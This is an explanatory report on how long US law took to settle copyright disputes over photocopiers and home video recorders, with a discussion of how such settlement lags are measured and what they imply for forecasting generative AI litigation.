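# How long law takes to settle disputes over a new technology

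## What counts as settled law, and how the wait is measured

When a new technology spreads, people often sue over it before any court or legislature has decided who owes what to whom, and an answer can take years. Lawyers usually call the law "settled" once rulings and statutes stop changing in ways that matter. The measured wait depends heavily on which events mark its start and end.

Home taping shows how the measured wait depends on the product and legal question chosen, even when all the dates are correct. *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up*, a 2026 study of six music technologies by Rosenblatt and Singer, counts 18 years. It starts in 1966, when record labels began selling albums on cassette and Philips brought out a cassette recorder that could tape songs off the radio. It stops in 1984, when the US Supreme Court held in *Sony v. Universal* that people may tape a television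 broadcast to watch later. But that case concerned video recorders, and counting from 1975, when Sony put its Betamax machine on sale, gives about nine years. One could also count 26 years, from the music cassette in 1966 to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which bars infringement suits against consumers who tape music for noncommercial use.

### How a lawsuit becomes a rule

Federal law governs copyright and patents in the United States, and a federal lawsuit normally starts in a district court, where a judge, sometimes with a jury, finds the facts and applies the law. The losing side can appeal. Twelve of the thirteen federal appeals courts cover regions known as circuits, and the thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals from the whole country. Three judges usually decide an appeal on the trial record, without hearing the witnesses again. The loser can then ask the Supreme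 Court to take the case, but the justices accept only several dozen of the thousands of requests they receive each year. A refusal leaves the appeals ruling in place and does not mean that the justices agree with it. Higher courts often send a case back to the trial judge with a corrected statement of the law (a "remand"), so one lawsuit can go through the appeals process twice.

A court's level determines whom its rulings bind. A district court's ruling binds the parties, and other judges may follow or ignore it. A published appeals ruling binds every district court in that circuit, as well as later panels of the same appeals court, until the full appeals court or the Supreme Court overrules it. The Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute binds every court in the country, though Congress can later amend the statute. Claims over accidents and injuries mostly fall under state law, where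 each state's highest court has the last word, so the answer can differ from state to state.

Most lawsuits never get far up this ladder, because the parties sign an out-of-court deal and the plaintiff drops the case. No judge then answers the legal question, and the deal binds only those who signed it. As Rosenblatt and Singer put it, such deals create precedents for business arrangements but not in law. Yet they treat US law on user-uploaded content as settled in 2013, when a trial judge ruled for YouTube against the media company Viacom. The two companies made a deal the following year, so no other judge had to follow that ruling.

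### Four terms that recur

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. Because judges weigh these factors case by case, a win for one product is only a rough guide to how the next will fare.

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else, such as a customer or user. In copyright law it mainly applies to those who knowingly help an infringer, and to those who could have supervised the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. It matters for new technology because copyright owners would much rather sue a product's manufacturer than its many users.

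A safe harbour is a statutory protection from liability for a company that meets stated conditions. The best-known one in copyright is in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects online services from damages over what their users upload, provided that, among other things, they take material down when its owner complains. Owners can still sue, arguing that a service failed to meet the conditions.

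A circuit split is a disagreement between federal appeals courts about what the law is, so the same conduct may be lawful in New York and unlawful in California. The Supreme Court often takes a case to end a split, but it has no duty to do so, and some splits last for decades.

### Five dates for each dispute

Five dates make it possible to compare disputes as different as photocopying and air crashes.

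| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Mass adoption | The year a technology was on offer to, and in wide use by, the public or a whole trade |
| First major lawsuit | The year someone filed the first important case on the main question |
| First binding appeals ruling | The year an appeals court first answered that question in a decision that lower courts had to follow |
| Settling event | The ruling, statute or stable licensing practice after which the main dispute stopped changing in a meaningful way |
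| Reopening | Any later ruling or statute that changed a rule which lawyers had treated as settled |

The settlement lag is the number of years from mass adoption to the settling event.

Mass adoption usually comes well after invention. Thomas Edison recorded sound on tin foil in 1877, but Rosenblatt and Singer measure the wait for records from 1901, when manufacturers could produce cylinders and discs in volume. A technology can also be on sale for years before it is widely used. Cassette recorders were in the shops by 1966 and outsold other kinds of tape recorder by 1968, but it was the end of the 1970s before a government study found that a fifth of Americans taped music at home. Measuring from wide use would therefore start the cassette wait later than 1966 and make it shorter. An error of three or four years matters much more when the lag is eight years than when it is seventy.

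The main question needs the same care, because one product can raise several. Records raised at least two. The first was whether a record company owed anything to the composer of the song. In 1908 the Supreme Court held, in a case about player pianos, that a piano roll was not a copy of the music, because a copy had to be something a person could see and read. Congress reversed the practical result in 1909 by giving composers a right over mechanical reproductions, while letting anyone make one by paying a royalty fixed in the statute. The second question was whether the recording itself could be copyrighted separately from the song, which Congress allowed in 1971. Counting from 1901, the first question took eight years to settle and the second took seventy.

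The piano-roll episode also shows why reopening needs its own date. In 1908 a lawyer had good reason to think the Supreme Court had settled the matter, but its decision lasted only a year. Congress had begun hearings while the case was pending, so an attentive lawyer might have hesitated. Whether an event has settled the law becomes clear only in hindsight, so a recent settling event deserves less trust than an old one.

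### How disputes end

Some disputes end with a ruling from the top court. The end of these disputes is the easiest to date, but a ruling covers only the facts before the court, and a slightly different product may start the argument again. Other disputes end with a statute, as the composers' claim did in 1909. Legislators can write a whole scheme, with royalty rates and exceptions, which judges generally cannot, but they can also fail to agree for a very long time. Bills to protect sound recordings came before Congress more than a dozen times after 1909 and failed. Broadcasters, jukebox makers, music publishers and the musicians' union each objected to one version or another.

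Finally, the question may stop mattering much, because the parties adopt a licensing practice they can live with or because customers move to a newer technology. Music taping mostly went this way. The US record industry asked Congress in 1982 for fees on tape recorders and blank tapes, but the electronics industry defeated the bills. Then the compact disc arrived, which sounded better than tape and at first could not be recorded on at home. By 1990 CDs brought in more revenue than cassettes. The labels' trade association eventually said that noncommercial copying of music onto analogue cassettes was acceptable, but did not call it legal.

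This kind of ending is the hardest to date because no court decision or statute marks it. Rosenblatt and Singer avoid the difficulty by ending the wait only at a court decision or a statute. As a result, the measured wait may continue long after the industry has stopped caring, or end while the commercial fight is still going.

### The idea that law lags

Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, a survey of research on law and science, traces the idea that law trails technology to the American sociologist William Ogburn. In 1922, Ogburn argued that some parts of a culture change faster than others, and that the slower parts fit badly until they adjust. He called the delay "cultural lag" and tried to measure it in the law on workplace injuries. In the nineteenth century, American courts made it very hard for injured workers to win damages from their employers. States began replacing that system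 with automatic compensation around 1910, and most industrial states had done so by 1915. Ogburn estimated that the need for such laws arose sometime between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

His method is weak because its starting point depends on his own judgement. Nobody had counted industrial accidents in 1870, so he applied a death rate from the 1910s to the 3.5 million men who did industrial work in 1870 and got 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought enough to justify a law. Someone else might have thought 500 enough. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the hypothesis, reports that critics attacked the concept for this subjectivity, though many intellectuals went on using it. Measuring from mass adoption avoids the worst of the problem because nobody has to decide when the law ought to have changed, but someone still has to judge which dispute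 was the main one.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others later described a related "pacing problem", in which technology speeds up while legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to update their rules and courts stay slow, so that some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under none. David Collingridge's dilemma of control, described in 1980, is also related. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can then foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. If Collingridge is right, judges and legislators spend part of any settlement lag learning about the technology, and a quicker answer would not always be better.

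The main objection to all this is that most new technology causes the law no trouble. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, notes that the electric can opener required no change in any law, and that a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules older than the windows. She retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. In her view, the picture of a race treats law and technology as if each were a single thing whose progress could be measured. A new technology may call for a special rule, leave it unclear how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having the rule. In vitro fertilisation made it unclear how old rules applied to a "mother", a word that had always meant one woman and could now mean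 two, and more careful drafting of custody statutes a century earlier could not have prevented this.

Jasanoff objects to the view that technology acts and law reacts. Her example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism. The Chief Justice wrote that courts could no more stop scientists from exploring the unknown than King Canute could command the tides. Yet she argues that the same ruling recognised a new kind of commodity and opened the way to investment and research. In copyright, too, the rule sometimes comes first. Congress wrote the safe harbour for online services seven years before YouTube existed, so the courts spent the following years deciding how to apply it.

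Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to policy, arguing that the general law of contract, injury and fraud already covers most of what artificial intelligence will bring, and that statutes aimed at one technology tend to protect incumbents and become outdated. Whether that policy is wise is a separate question from how long disputes last. A judge who applies only old law to a new product still has to decide the case, and the losing side can appeal.

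### What the famous cases leave out

Technologies that caused little legal dispute, such as the can opener, matter for forecasting because they affect the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The cases a forecaster picks as comparable are called the reference class. It usually includes photocopiers, video recorders and file-sharing programs because people fought over them for years. Rosenblatt and Singer leave out the compact disc, which transformed the music business, because they say it raised no significant new copyright issue. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their sample contains no technologies that caused little dispute.

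So a set of famous disputes can show roughly how long a serious legal fight over a new technology lasts, but not how likely a technology is to cause one. It will also make the law look slower than it generally is. For generative AI, the length is more useful to know, since copyright owners have already sued the companies that make it dozens of times. Even the estimate of length is somewhat biased toward long fights, because disputes that reach the Supreme Court are easier to remember than those that ended after one appeal.

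Open disputes push the error the other way. A case still open when someone measures it is censored, meaning that only its minimum lag is known. Suppose four disputes closed after 8, 10, 12 and 18 years and a fifth is still open after 25. The average is 12 years without the open dispute and at least 14.6 with it. The median of all five is safer here because it is 12 years however long the fifth dispute lasts. Censoring affects recent technologies most. One that spread in 2005 cannot yet show a lag of more than 21 years, so a list of closed disputes will tend to make modern law look quick.

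Whether a case is still open can be a matter of opinion. American AM and FM stations pay nothing to record labels or performers for the recordings they play, and a bill to change that was before Congress in 2026. Rosenblatt and Singer count radio as settled in 1995, when Congress created a royalty for digital transmissions, which gives a lag of 71 years from the first national networks in 1924. Someone who takes the labels' original complaint as the main dispute would count radio as still open, a censored case with a lag of at least 102 years.

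## Photocopying

The photocopying dispute has a fairly clear start date and two plausible end dates, eighteen years apart. Libraries had photographed pages for readers since the early twentieth century, but the process was slow and costly until 1959, when the Haloid Company, soon renamed Xerox, brought out its 914 copier. Customers had 10,000 of them by 1962, according to *Copyright Law*, a survey Bill Rosenblatt wrote for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells copying licences. *The Photocopying Revolution and the Copyright Crisis* (Weinberg, 1975) cites 3.6 billion copies in 1962 and 27.5 billion in 1967, and puts the total at about 50 billion by the mid-1970s. These counts are rough, since Xerox estimated 14 billion for 1966 and output is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a year, but nobody doubts that copying was increasing.

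Publishers and libraries already had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" from 1935, which let a library give a scholar a single photographic copy of part of a work, without profit, in place of lending the original. The agreement had no legal force, but Weinberg thinks it guided most large libraries for the next forty years. The new photocopiers strained it even where librarians kept to its terms, because a library making one copy at a time could now hand out a hundred thousand a year.

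### Seven years of litigation and no national rule

In February 1968 Williams & Wilkins, a Baltimore publisher of 37 medical journals, sued the United States over copying by two government libraries. The library of the National Institutes of Health copied about 930,000 pages in 1970 for its own researchers. The National Library of Medicine sent about 1.2 million pages to other libraries and institutions in 1968, free of charge. The publisher wanted a royalty of two cents a page. Using a 90-day sample, the National Library of Medicine worked out that it would have owed $250 to $300, which its director called surprisingly little. Federal law let the publisher seek money from the government but not an order to stop the copying.

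In 1972 the trial commissioner, who heard the evidence, ruled for the publisher. He found that the copying had probably lost the publisher some subscriptions, and that everyone who requested a copy was a potential subscriber or at least a potential source of royalties. In 1973 the full U.S. Court of Claims reversed him by four votes to three in *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States*.

The majority thought that the publisher had assumed harm without proving it. Subscriptions to *Medicine*, one of the four journals in the suit, had risen from about 2,800 to 5,400 in ten years. But research would plainly suffer if the copying stopped, because back issues and reprints were hard to get. The 1909 statute also gave the judges no guidance on copying machines. They could approve or condemn the copying, but they could not set a royalty or design a licensing scheme. So they gave the libraries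 the benefit of the doubt until Congress acted, and hoped their ruling would be only a "holding operation".

Chief Judge Cowen, dissenting, pointed out that the publisher had never asked the libraries to stop, only to pay. He also saw no difference between giving one reader ten copies of an article and giving ten readers one copy each, as the libraries routinely did. A 1966 federal handbook on copiers, issued when agencies had about 55,000 of them, was awkward for the government's case because it told staff they could not copy copyrighted material without permission.

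The case then went to the Supreme Court, where Justice Blackmun took no part and the other eight justices split evenly. *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975) therefore affirmed the lower court's judgment in little more than a sentence and set no precedent. The Court of Claims heard only claims against the federal government, so its ruling bound no court that might hear a suit against a university, a company or a copy shop. Its majority had also limited the decision to the two libraries and the evidence before it.

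### What Congress wrote in 1976

During the case, Congress continued its years-long revision of the 1909 statute, which it finished in 1976. Two sections of the new Copyright Act apply to photocopying.

Section 107 put fair use into the statute for the first time. It sets out the four factors and gives examples of purposes that may qualify, including research and teaching ("including multiple copies for classroom use"). Congress meant to restate the doctrine judges had developed, not to change it. A company whose scientists copied articles could therefore point to the word "research", and a publisher to the factor on market harm.

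Section 108 gives libraries and archives a much more specific permission, in addition to fair use. The library must be open to the public or to outside researchers in its field, make the copy without commercial advantage, and include a copyright notice. It may then give a reader one copy of a single article from a journal issue, or of a small part of another work, if the reader keeps the copy and the library has no notice that the reader wants it for anything except private study, scholarship or research. A library is not liable for what readers do on unsupervised machines if it displays a copyright warning beside them.

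The permission covers "isolated and unrelated" copying and excludes "systematic" copying, which is close to what Williams & Wilkins had complained of. Libraries may still exchange copies, unless the receiving library gets so many that they replace a subscription.

Rosenblatt's survey therefore wrongly states that no provision about photocopying entered the 1976 Act. The mistake may come from an earlier bill. The survey's footnote refers to a 1967 House committee report on that bill, in which the committee opposed a specific provision on library photocopying. But Congress changed its position over the next nine years.

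Negotiators supplied numbers that the statute left out. Publishers, authors and a committee of educational organisations agreed on guidelines for schools and colleges. A teacher with no time to ask permission could copy a short piece, such as an article of under 2,500 words, for each pupil. Teachers could do this up to nine times per course per term, and the copies could not replace an anthology. Organisations of university professors and law schools objected that the limits were too tight for higher education. A commission that Congress had created to study copyright and new technology brokered a second set of guidelines for interlibrary loans. A library could request up to five articles a year from the last five years of any one journal. Neither set is law, though judges have consulted them, and libraries adopted the second as a working rule.

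The dispute over library photocopying was largely settled within 17 years of the Xerox 914's release. Businesses were in a different position because few corporate libraries were open to outsiders and their copying served a commercial purpose.

### A market for licences

The congressional committees had also urged publishers and users to set up a clearinghouse where people could buy permission quickly and cheaply. A publishers' task force created the Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit that opened on 1 January 1978, the day the new Act took effect.

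The trial ruling in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (Leval, 1992) gives the fullest neutral account of how the Center worked, which matters to the later court rulings. At first, users could copy anything the Center covered if they reported each copy afterwards and paid the publisher's fee, printed on the article's first page. The fee for the *Journal of Catalysis* was $2, rising to $3 in 1983. Companies disliked keeping logs and feared that a list of copied articles would show competitors where their research was heading. In 1983 the Center added an annual licence, which allowed companies unlimited internal copying. The Center calculated the fee from a sample of the company's copying, its number of employees and the publishers' prices.

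Sales were slow. By January 1991 about 400 users were reporting copy by copy and just over 100 companies held the annual licence. R. Bruce Rich, the Center's outside counsel since 1980, explains why in *Creating Solutions Together* (Wasoff, Seeley and Rich 2020), a collection that the Center published. His account is partisan but candid on this point. Nobody outside a company could see what its staff copied, no publisher was suing, and the boundaries of fair use were vague. Many companies argued that fair use protected them. The Association of American Publishers therefore organised a test case, with the explicit aim of establishing the Center as a legitimate way to pay.

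### How the licence market changed fair use

A ruling came first against an easier target, Kinko's, a chain of copy shops that sold university students bound packets of photocopied book chapters without paying the publishers. Some excerpts ran to dozens of pages. In 1991 a federal judge in New York rejected the chain's fair-use defence and awarded $510,000 in damages. Kinko's did not take the case through an appeal, so the decision bound nobody else, although other copy shops had good reason to notice it.

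In 1985, six publishers brought a test case against the oil company Texaco on behalf of journal publishers generally. Texaco's 400 to 500 research scientists regularly copied articles for their files. To keep the trial manageable, the parties agreed to try fair use on the files of one arbitrarily chosen scientist, Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer at Beacon, New York. The publishers picked eight items that he had copied in full from the *Journal of Catalysis*. At the Center's prices, the eight would have cost at most $24, while an institutional subscription to the journal cost $828 in 1989.

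Texaco argued that industrial research depended on such copies, which scientists could annotate, file and take into a laboratory without risking the original. Leval ruled for the publishers in July 1992. The federal appeals court in New York upheld his ruling by two votes to one, in an opinion by Newman (1994), *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*.

The appeals court found the evidence of lost subscriptions weak, much as the Court of Claims had in 1973, but it treated licence fees differently. The 1973 majority had refused to count lost royalties as harm, because a publisher can lose a royalty only if it had the right to charge one, and whether it had that right was the question before the court. Texaco made the same objection. In the passage that Wasoff and colleagues reproduce, the appeals court answered that an unauthorised use could sensibly be considered less fair when there was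 a ready way to pay for it. It said the reasoning would be circular only if the availability of payment decided the whole case, and here it was one consideration among several. The court counted lost fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It also noted that Congress, by drawing section 108 narrowly, had implied that photocopying fees were part of an article's value.

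Judge Jacobs, who dissented, thought the reasoning was still circular. He argued that a real market in licences would form only once courts had rejected Texaco's defence, yet the court needed a market to reject it. The history gives him some support. Most companies had declined the licence because they believed they did not need one, and the publishers sued partly to change their minds. The majority's better argument is that the market was no longer just hypothetical by 1994, since more than a hundred large companies, including eleven major oil companies, were already paying for licences.

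Texaco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case but settled before the justices could take it up. It paid a substantial sum and agreed to take the Center's licence for several years.

Courts soon applied the same reasoning to copy shops again. Michigan Document Services, a shop in Ann Arbor, sold course packets to students and, unlike most of its competitors, refused to pay permission fees. A panel of the regional federal appeals court ruled for the shop in early 1996. The full court set that decision aside and in November ruled for the publishers, eight to five, in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services*, relying heavily on the fees that other shops paid. The Georgia Attorney General had filed a brief supporting the shop, arguing that the judges in the Kinko's and Texaco cases were in effect amending the copyright statute. That is a reasonable objection about who should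 make the rule, but Congress left those two decisions alone.

### Seventeen years or thirty-five

Counting from 1959, the settlement lag is 17 years if the 1976 Act settled the matter and 35 if Texaco did. (Rosenblatt's published figure is 36, because he dates the ruling by the amended opinion of 1995.) The 1959 start is reasonable because the Court of Claims found that the surge in copying began about 1960. Counting from 1962, when the machines were already common, would shorten each lag by three years.

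The better date for the settlement of the photocopying dispute is 1994, not 1976, so the lag is 35 years. In 1976 Congress answered the question raised by the only major lawsuit up to then, and its answer for libraries has lasted. But the broader dispute was over whether an institution that routinely copies whole articles for its researchers has to pay for them, and for businesses the statute left that to section 107. The publishers' licence, the companies' refusal to buy it and the test case all came after 1976, so the dispute was still changing in ways that affected payments. It largely stopped changing after 1994. By the Center's own count, more than 50,000 organisations, including 76 of the Fortune 100, now operate under its annual licence.

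The dispute was not fully settled by that date. The Texaco ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so elsewhere the question was settled mostly through licensing. Two years later, judges in another region were still divided in the Michigan case, although it concerned shops that sold copies, not companies that used them internally. In 1999 the U.S. Department of Justice advised that copying by federal agencies was not automatically fair use and depended on the circumstances, even though the government had won its case in 1973.

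In a related dispute, three academic publishers sued Georgia State University in 2008 over scanned course readings. The case lasted twelve years and went to the appeals court twice. The trial judge ultimately found most of the disputed excerpts to be fair use, although Wasoff and colleagues present the outcome as a defeat for unlicensed copying in education. The case does not count as a reopening because it concerned digital copies at a public university and did not change the rule for companies. The 1973 decision does not count as the first binding appeals ruling because it applied only to claims against the federal government.

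| Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1968 (Williams & Wilkins) | 1994 (Texaco) | 1994 (Texaco) | None |

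## Home video recorders

The fight over home video recorders ended much sooner than the one over photocopiers, mainly because the film studios sued before many people owned a recorder. Sony put the Betamax on sale in 1975. It recorded television programmes onto a cassette, and its timer let people record while they were out. In the late 1970s it cost between $875 and $1,000. JVC brought out the rival VHS format in 1976, and *The Triumph of VHS over Beta* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1991) dates Sony's loss of the lead to 1978. The lawsuit was about the Betamax, but its outcome mattered just as much to the makers of VHS machines.

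Universal and Disney sued Sony in the federal trial court in Los Angeles in November 1976. Rosenblatt and Singer, whose 18-year figure for home taping ends with this case, date the suit to 1978, but the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) gives 1976. By March 1977 the trial judge had already issued one ruling, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corp. of America* (1977). Universal's parent company, MCA, was about to test its own videodisc system, and Universal might have sued partly to keep the Betamax from taking the market first, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case*.

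The studios asked for damages, a share of Sony's profits, and an order that Sony either stop selling the machine or make it unable to record copyrighted programmes. They wanted nothing from viewers. The one viewer they sued, William Griffiths, was a client of their law firm who had agreed to be a defendant, and they waived any claim to damages from him. They needed someone like him because Sony could be responsible for infringement only if its customers were infringing.

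### What owners did with the machine

Judge Warren Ferguson of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California heard the case for five weeks in early 1979. His opinion, *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of Amer* (1979), describes two telephone surveys of video recorder owners from the summer of 1978. The studios' pollster interviewed 805 people and Sony's interviewed 998.

Both surveys found that most owners mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", or recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners did this half or most of the time. In Sony's, 96% had recorded a programme they would otherwise have missed, and 70.4% of the recordings that owners had played in the past month had been watched only once.

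But owners also kept tapes, as Sony's advertisements had encouraged by telling people to "build a library". The average owner had about 32 cassettes in the studios' survey and 25 in Sony's. Griffiths had about 100. He had meant to build a library but found it too expensive, at about $21 for a three-hour tape, and had begun to record over the old ones.

The studios also worried that viewers would skip the commercials that paid for the programmes. Sony's survey suggested that such skipping was limited. Owners made 82.4% of their recordings while they were out or watching another channel, so they could not pause the recording during commercials. They fast-forwarded through commercials in about a quarter of playbacks. About 82% of owners watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and 83% said their cinema-going had not changed.

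The respondents were the first buyers of an expensive machine, and the two sides had hired the pollsters, so the figures are weak evidence of how a mass public would behave. The studios' admissions were probably more damaging to their case. They conceded that the Betamax had not yet cost them a measurable amount of money, and 1978 was the most profitable year in the history of Universal's theatrical film division. Their executives predicted that taping would exhaust the demand for reruns and split the live audience, but none could say when this would happen or how many machines it would take.

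### Two reversals

Ferguson ruled for Sony in October 1979. He reasoned that the studios had chosen to broadcast their programmes free and that the copying was private and noncommercial. When Congress gave copyright to sound recordings in 1971, a House committee had said that it did not mean to restrain home taping of music, and he found no sign that Congress wanted a stricter rule for television. Even if the viewers were infringing, he would not have held Sony liable, because a company that sells a typewriter or a camera is not responsible for every use of it. His ruling did not cover pay or cable television, tape swapping, the duplication of tapes, or recording for use outside the home.

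The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed Ferguson two years later in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corp. of America* (1981). The three judges thought the 1971 committee's remark was only about music, which people were already taping freely. They held that fair use protects "productive" copying, such as quotation in a new work, but not copying for the viewer's convenience. Ferguson had drawn on the 1973 Court of Claims decision that let government libraries photocopy journal articles. The Ninth Circuit, which was not bound by that decision, found it "singularly unpersuasive" and added that losing access to a Disney cartoon hardly compared with the harm to medical research that had worried the Court of Claims.

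The judges also rejected the comparison with typewriters and cameras. Nearly all television was copyrighted, they said, and people bought recorders mainly to copy it, so the companies that made, advertised and sold the Betamax were liable. They sent the case back for Ferguson to choose a remedy and suggested a continuing royalty as a possible alternative to a ban.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear Sony's appeal in 1982. The justices heard argument in January 1983, did not decide the case that term, and ordered a second argument for October. On 17 January 1984 they reversed the Ninth Circuit by five votes to four.

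### The two holdings

The first holding concerns the maker's liability. The copyright statute did not say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable for a buyer's infringement if the article is suitable for substantial non-infringing use. Otherwise a patent owner could control the sale of a product that people also use for many other things. Applied to copyright, the rule protects the sale of copying equipment, which need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

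The studios had relied on a 1911 case in which the Court held a film company liable for an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* that other people exhibited. Stevens answered that the company had supplied the infringing work, while Sony supplied only a machine and had no contact with its customers after the sale.

He found two kinds of lawful use. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of television programming, and many other producers did not mind home taping. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey had testified that they had no objection. A ruling against Sony would have let two studios decide for all of them whether home taping was allowed. The majority did not say how much lawful use is enough, because it thought time-shifting would pass any test. The Supreme Court later considered how far the rule applies in the Grokster and Cox cases on file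 sharing.

The second holding is that time-shifting is fair use even when the copyright owner objects. Viewers could already watch the programme free, so copying the whole of it counted against them less than it normally would. Because they were not copying for profit, the studios had to show "some meaningful likelihood of future harm", and they failed to do so. A court could presume that harm if the copying were commercial.

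Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenting justices, said he knew of no case in which a court had found it fair to copy a work solely for the copier's benefit. He argued that if a scholar cannot afford to quote an earlier work, the public loses what the scholar would have written, but if a viewer decides that a programme costs too much, only the viewer loses. He saw no reason to make authors subsidise the viewer. This is persuasive as an account of what fair use had usually covered.

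The deciding disagreement, though, was over who had to prove harm. The Ninth Circuit thought it unfair to make copyright owners prove a harm that was bound to be speculative, while the Supreme Court thought it wrong to forbid a use that nobody had shown to be harmful. With so few machines in use at the time of the trial, neither side could prove much about the future, so whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose. The studios got a quick answer by suing early, but they had to argue from predictions.

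### One home in ten

Household ownership was still low when the Supreme Court ruled. The table combines trade figures from *Home Video and Distribution of Films* with household shares from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The 1980 share comes from IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*.

| Year | Stage of the case | Recorders sold to dealers | Homes with a recorder |
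|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Trial; ruling for Sony | 0.5 million | no figure |
| 1980 | Appeal pending | 0.8 million | about 1% |
| 1981 | Ninth Circuit reverses | 1.4 million | no figure |
| 1982 | Supreme Court takes the case | 2.0 million | no figure |
| 1983 | Two rounds of argument | 4.1 million | 5.5% |
| 1984 | Final ruling for Sony, in January | no figure | 10.7% |
| 1985 | Closed | no figure | 20.9% |
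| 1986 | Closed | no figure | 36.0% |
| 1987 | Closed | no figure | 48.7% |

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a higher market-research estimate of about 30% for the end of 1985, but this would agree fairly well with the Census figures if those describe the early part of each year. The sales figures also fit, since dealers bought 8.8 million recorders between 1979 and 1983 and the country had roughly 75 million homes with television at the time of the trial.

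The law settled when about one in ten homes had a recorder, three or four years before half did. The lag is therefore about zero if measured from when a tenth of homes had one, and negative if measured from when half did.

The boom in sales after the Supreme Court's ruling owed more to falling prices than to the ruling, though a ban would certainly have stopped it. According to Project DisCo's *Why You Should Care About The 30th Anniversary of Betamax*, a post on a technology-policy blog, the case "paved the way for innovation". But sales had already almost tripled between 1981 and 1983, when the latest ruling from any court was that home taping was illegal and that the makers were liable for it. Over the same period, the average wholesale price fell from about $930 to $525, calculated by dividing the trade's dollar sales by the number of machines.

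### Congress waits, and the studios find a market

Samuelson (2025) recalls in *Generative AI*, a conference talk on earlier copyright fights, that while the case was pending, some bills in Congress would have exempted home taping and others would have allowed it in return for a compulsory licence fee. Congress chose to wait for the Court, and none of the bills became law. A strict law was hard to vote for because about 5 million households owned recorders by the time the case reached the justices, and under Universal's theory every one that had taped a programme without permission was an infringer.

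Stevens wrote that Congress might well "take a fresh look at this new technology" but that the Court could not apply laws Congress had not written. The Court of Claims had said much the same about photocopying in 1973, and Congress passed a library provision three years later. But it passed nothing on video, so the Court's ruling remained the law.

The studios had less reason to press for a law as the 1980s went on, because the recorder they had tried to stop became a way to sell films. Small shops bought films on cassette and rented them out, and the Museum of Broadcast Communications calls these shops the key to the recorder's spread. Cheap rentals gave people more reason to own a recorder, and as more people owned one, the studios released more films on tape. At trial, studio executives had treated the recorder almost entirely as a threat to television reruns and cinema tickets. The Supreme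 Court's opinion already listed prerecorded tapes among the ways the studios made money.

This outcome partly supports Stevens's reluctance to act on predicted harm. Most of the new money came from watching bought or rented tapes, not from time-shifting, and the studios might also have earned it under a royalty. Still, the outcome shows that about four years after the recorder went on sale, people who knew the film business extremely well could not foresee what the recorder would do to it.

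### Digital audio tape

The music industry then had a similar fight over Digital Audio Tape, a cassette format Sony introduced in 1987 that could make near-perfect copies of compact discs. In 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued. In *Cahn v. Sony*, they tried to avoid the 1984 result by arguing, as Samuelson explains, that the machines should be outlawed because people would mostly use them to make permanent copies of recorded music, not temporary ones. But a study for Congress found that four in ten Americans taped music at home, so a ban on all private copying was not plausible.

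The two sides made an out-of-court deal, which Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act protects home tapers from infringement suits and requires digital audio recorders to include a system that lets people copy an original but not copy the copy. It also charges a levy of 2% of the wholesale price on digital recorders, with a cap, and 3% on blank digital media. The money goes into a fund for copyright owners and performers. The bills that failed in 1982 would have charged up to 25% on tape recorders.

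The Act came only five years after Digital Audio Tape, but it had little effect because consumers never took to the format, which survived mainly in recording studios and as computer backup. The computer industry had lobbied to keep hard drives out of the Act, and music soon moved onto them. In *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia*, the record labels sued the maker of an early portable MP3 player and lost in 1999 because the player copied its files from a computer. The 1992 definitions fitted a format that few people bought, while the general rule from 1984 could be argued over for any new copying machine.

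### Nine years or none

The 1984 decision settled the dispute over home video recorders. Congress never changed that ruling, and later disputes over the maker's liability did not affect viewers' freedom to time-shift. The 1992 Act did not reopen the question, because it deals only with audio.

The start date is harder to choose. The Betamax went on sale in 1975 but was not in wide use until about 1984, so counting from mass adoption, strictly defined, gives a lag of about zero. Counting from the product's launch, as with the Xerox 914 for photocopying, gives nine years. The choice changed the photocopying figure by only three years, because customers adopted photocopiers so quickly. For video recorders, it determines whether the legal system looks fairly slow or seems to have finished before most people had bought the machine. Nine years is the better figure to compare with photocopying,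 but it measures how long the question stayed open rather than how long the general public lived with an uncertain rule.

| Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 (first sale); about 1984 (one home in ten) | 1976 (Sony v. Universal) | 1981 (Ninth Circuit, reversed in 1984) | 1984 (Supreme Court) | None for home video |

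## Digital music sampling

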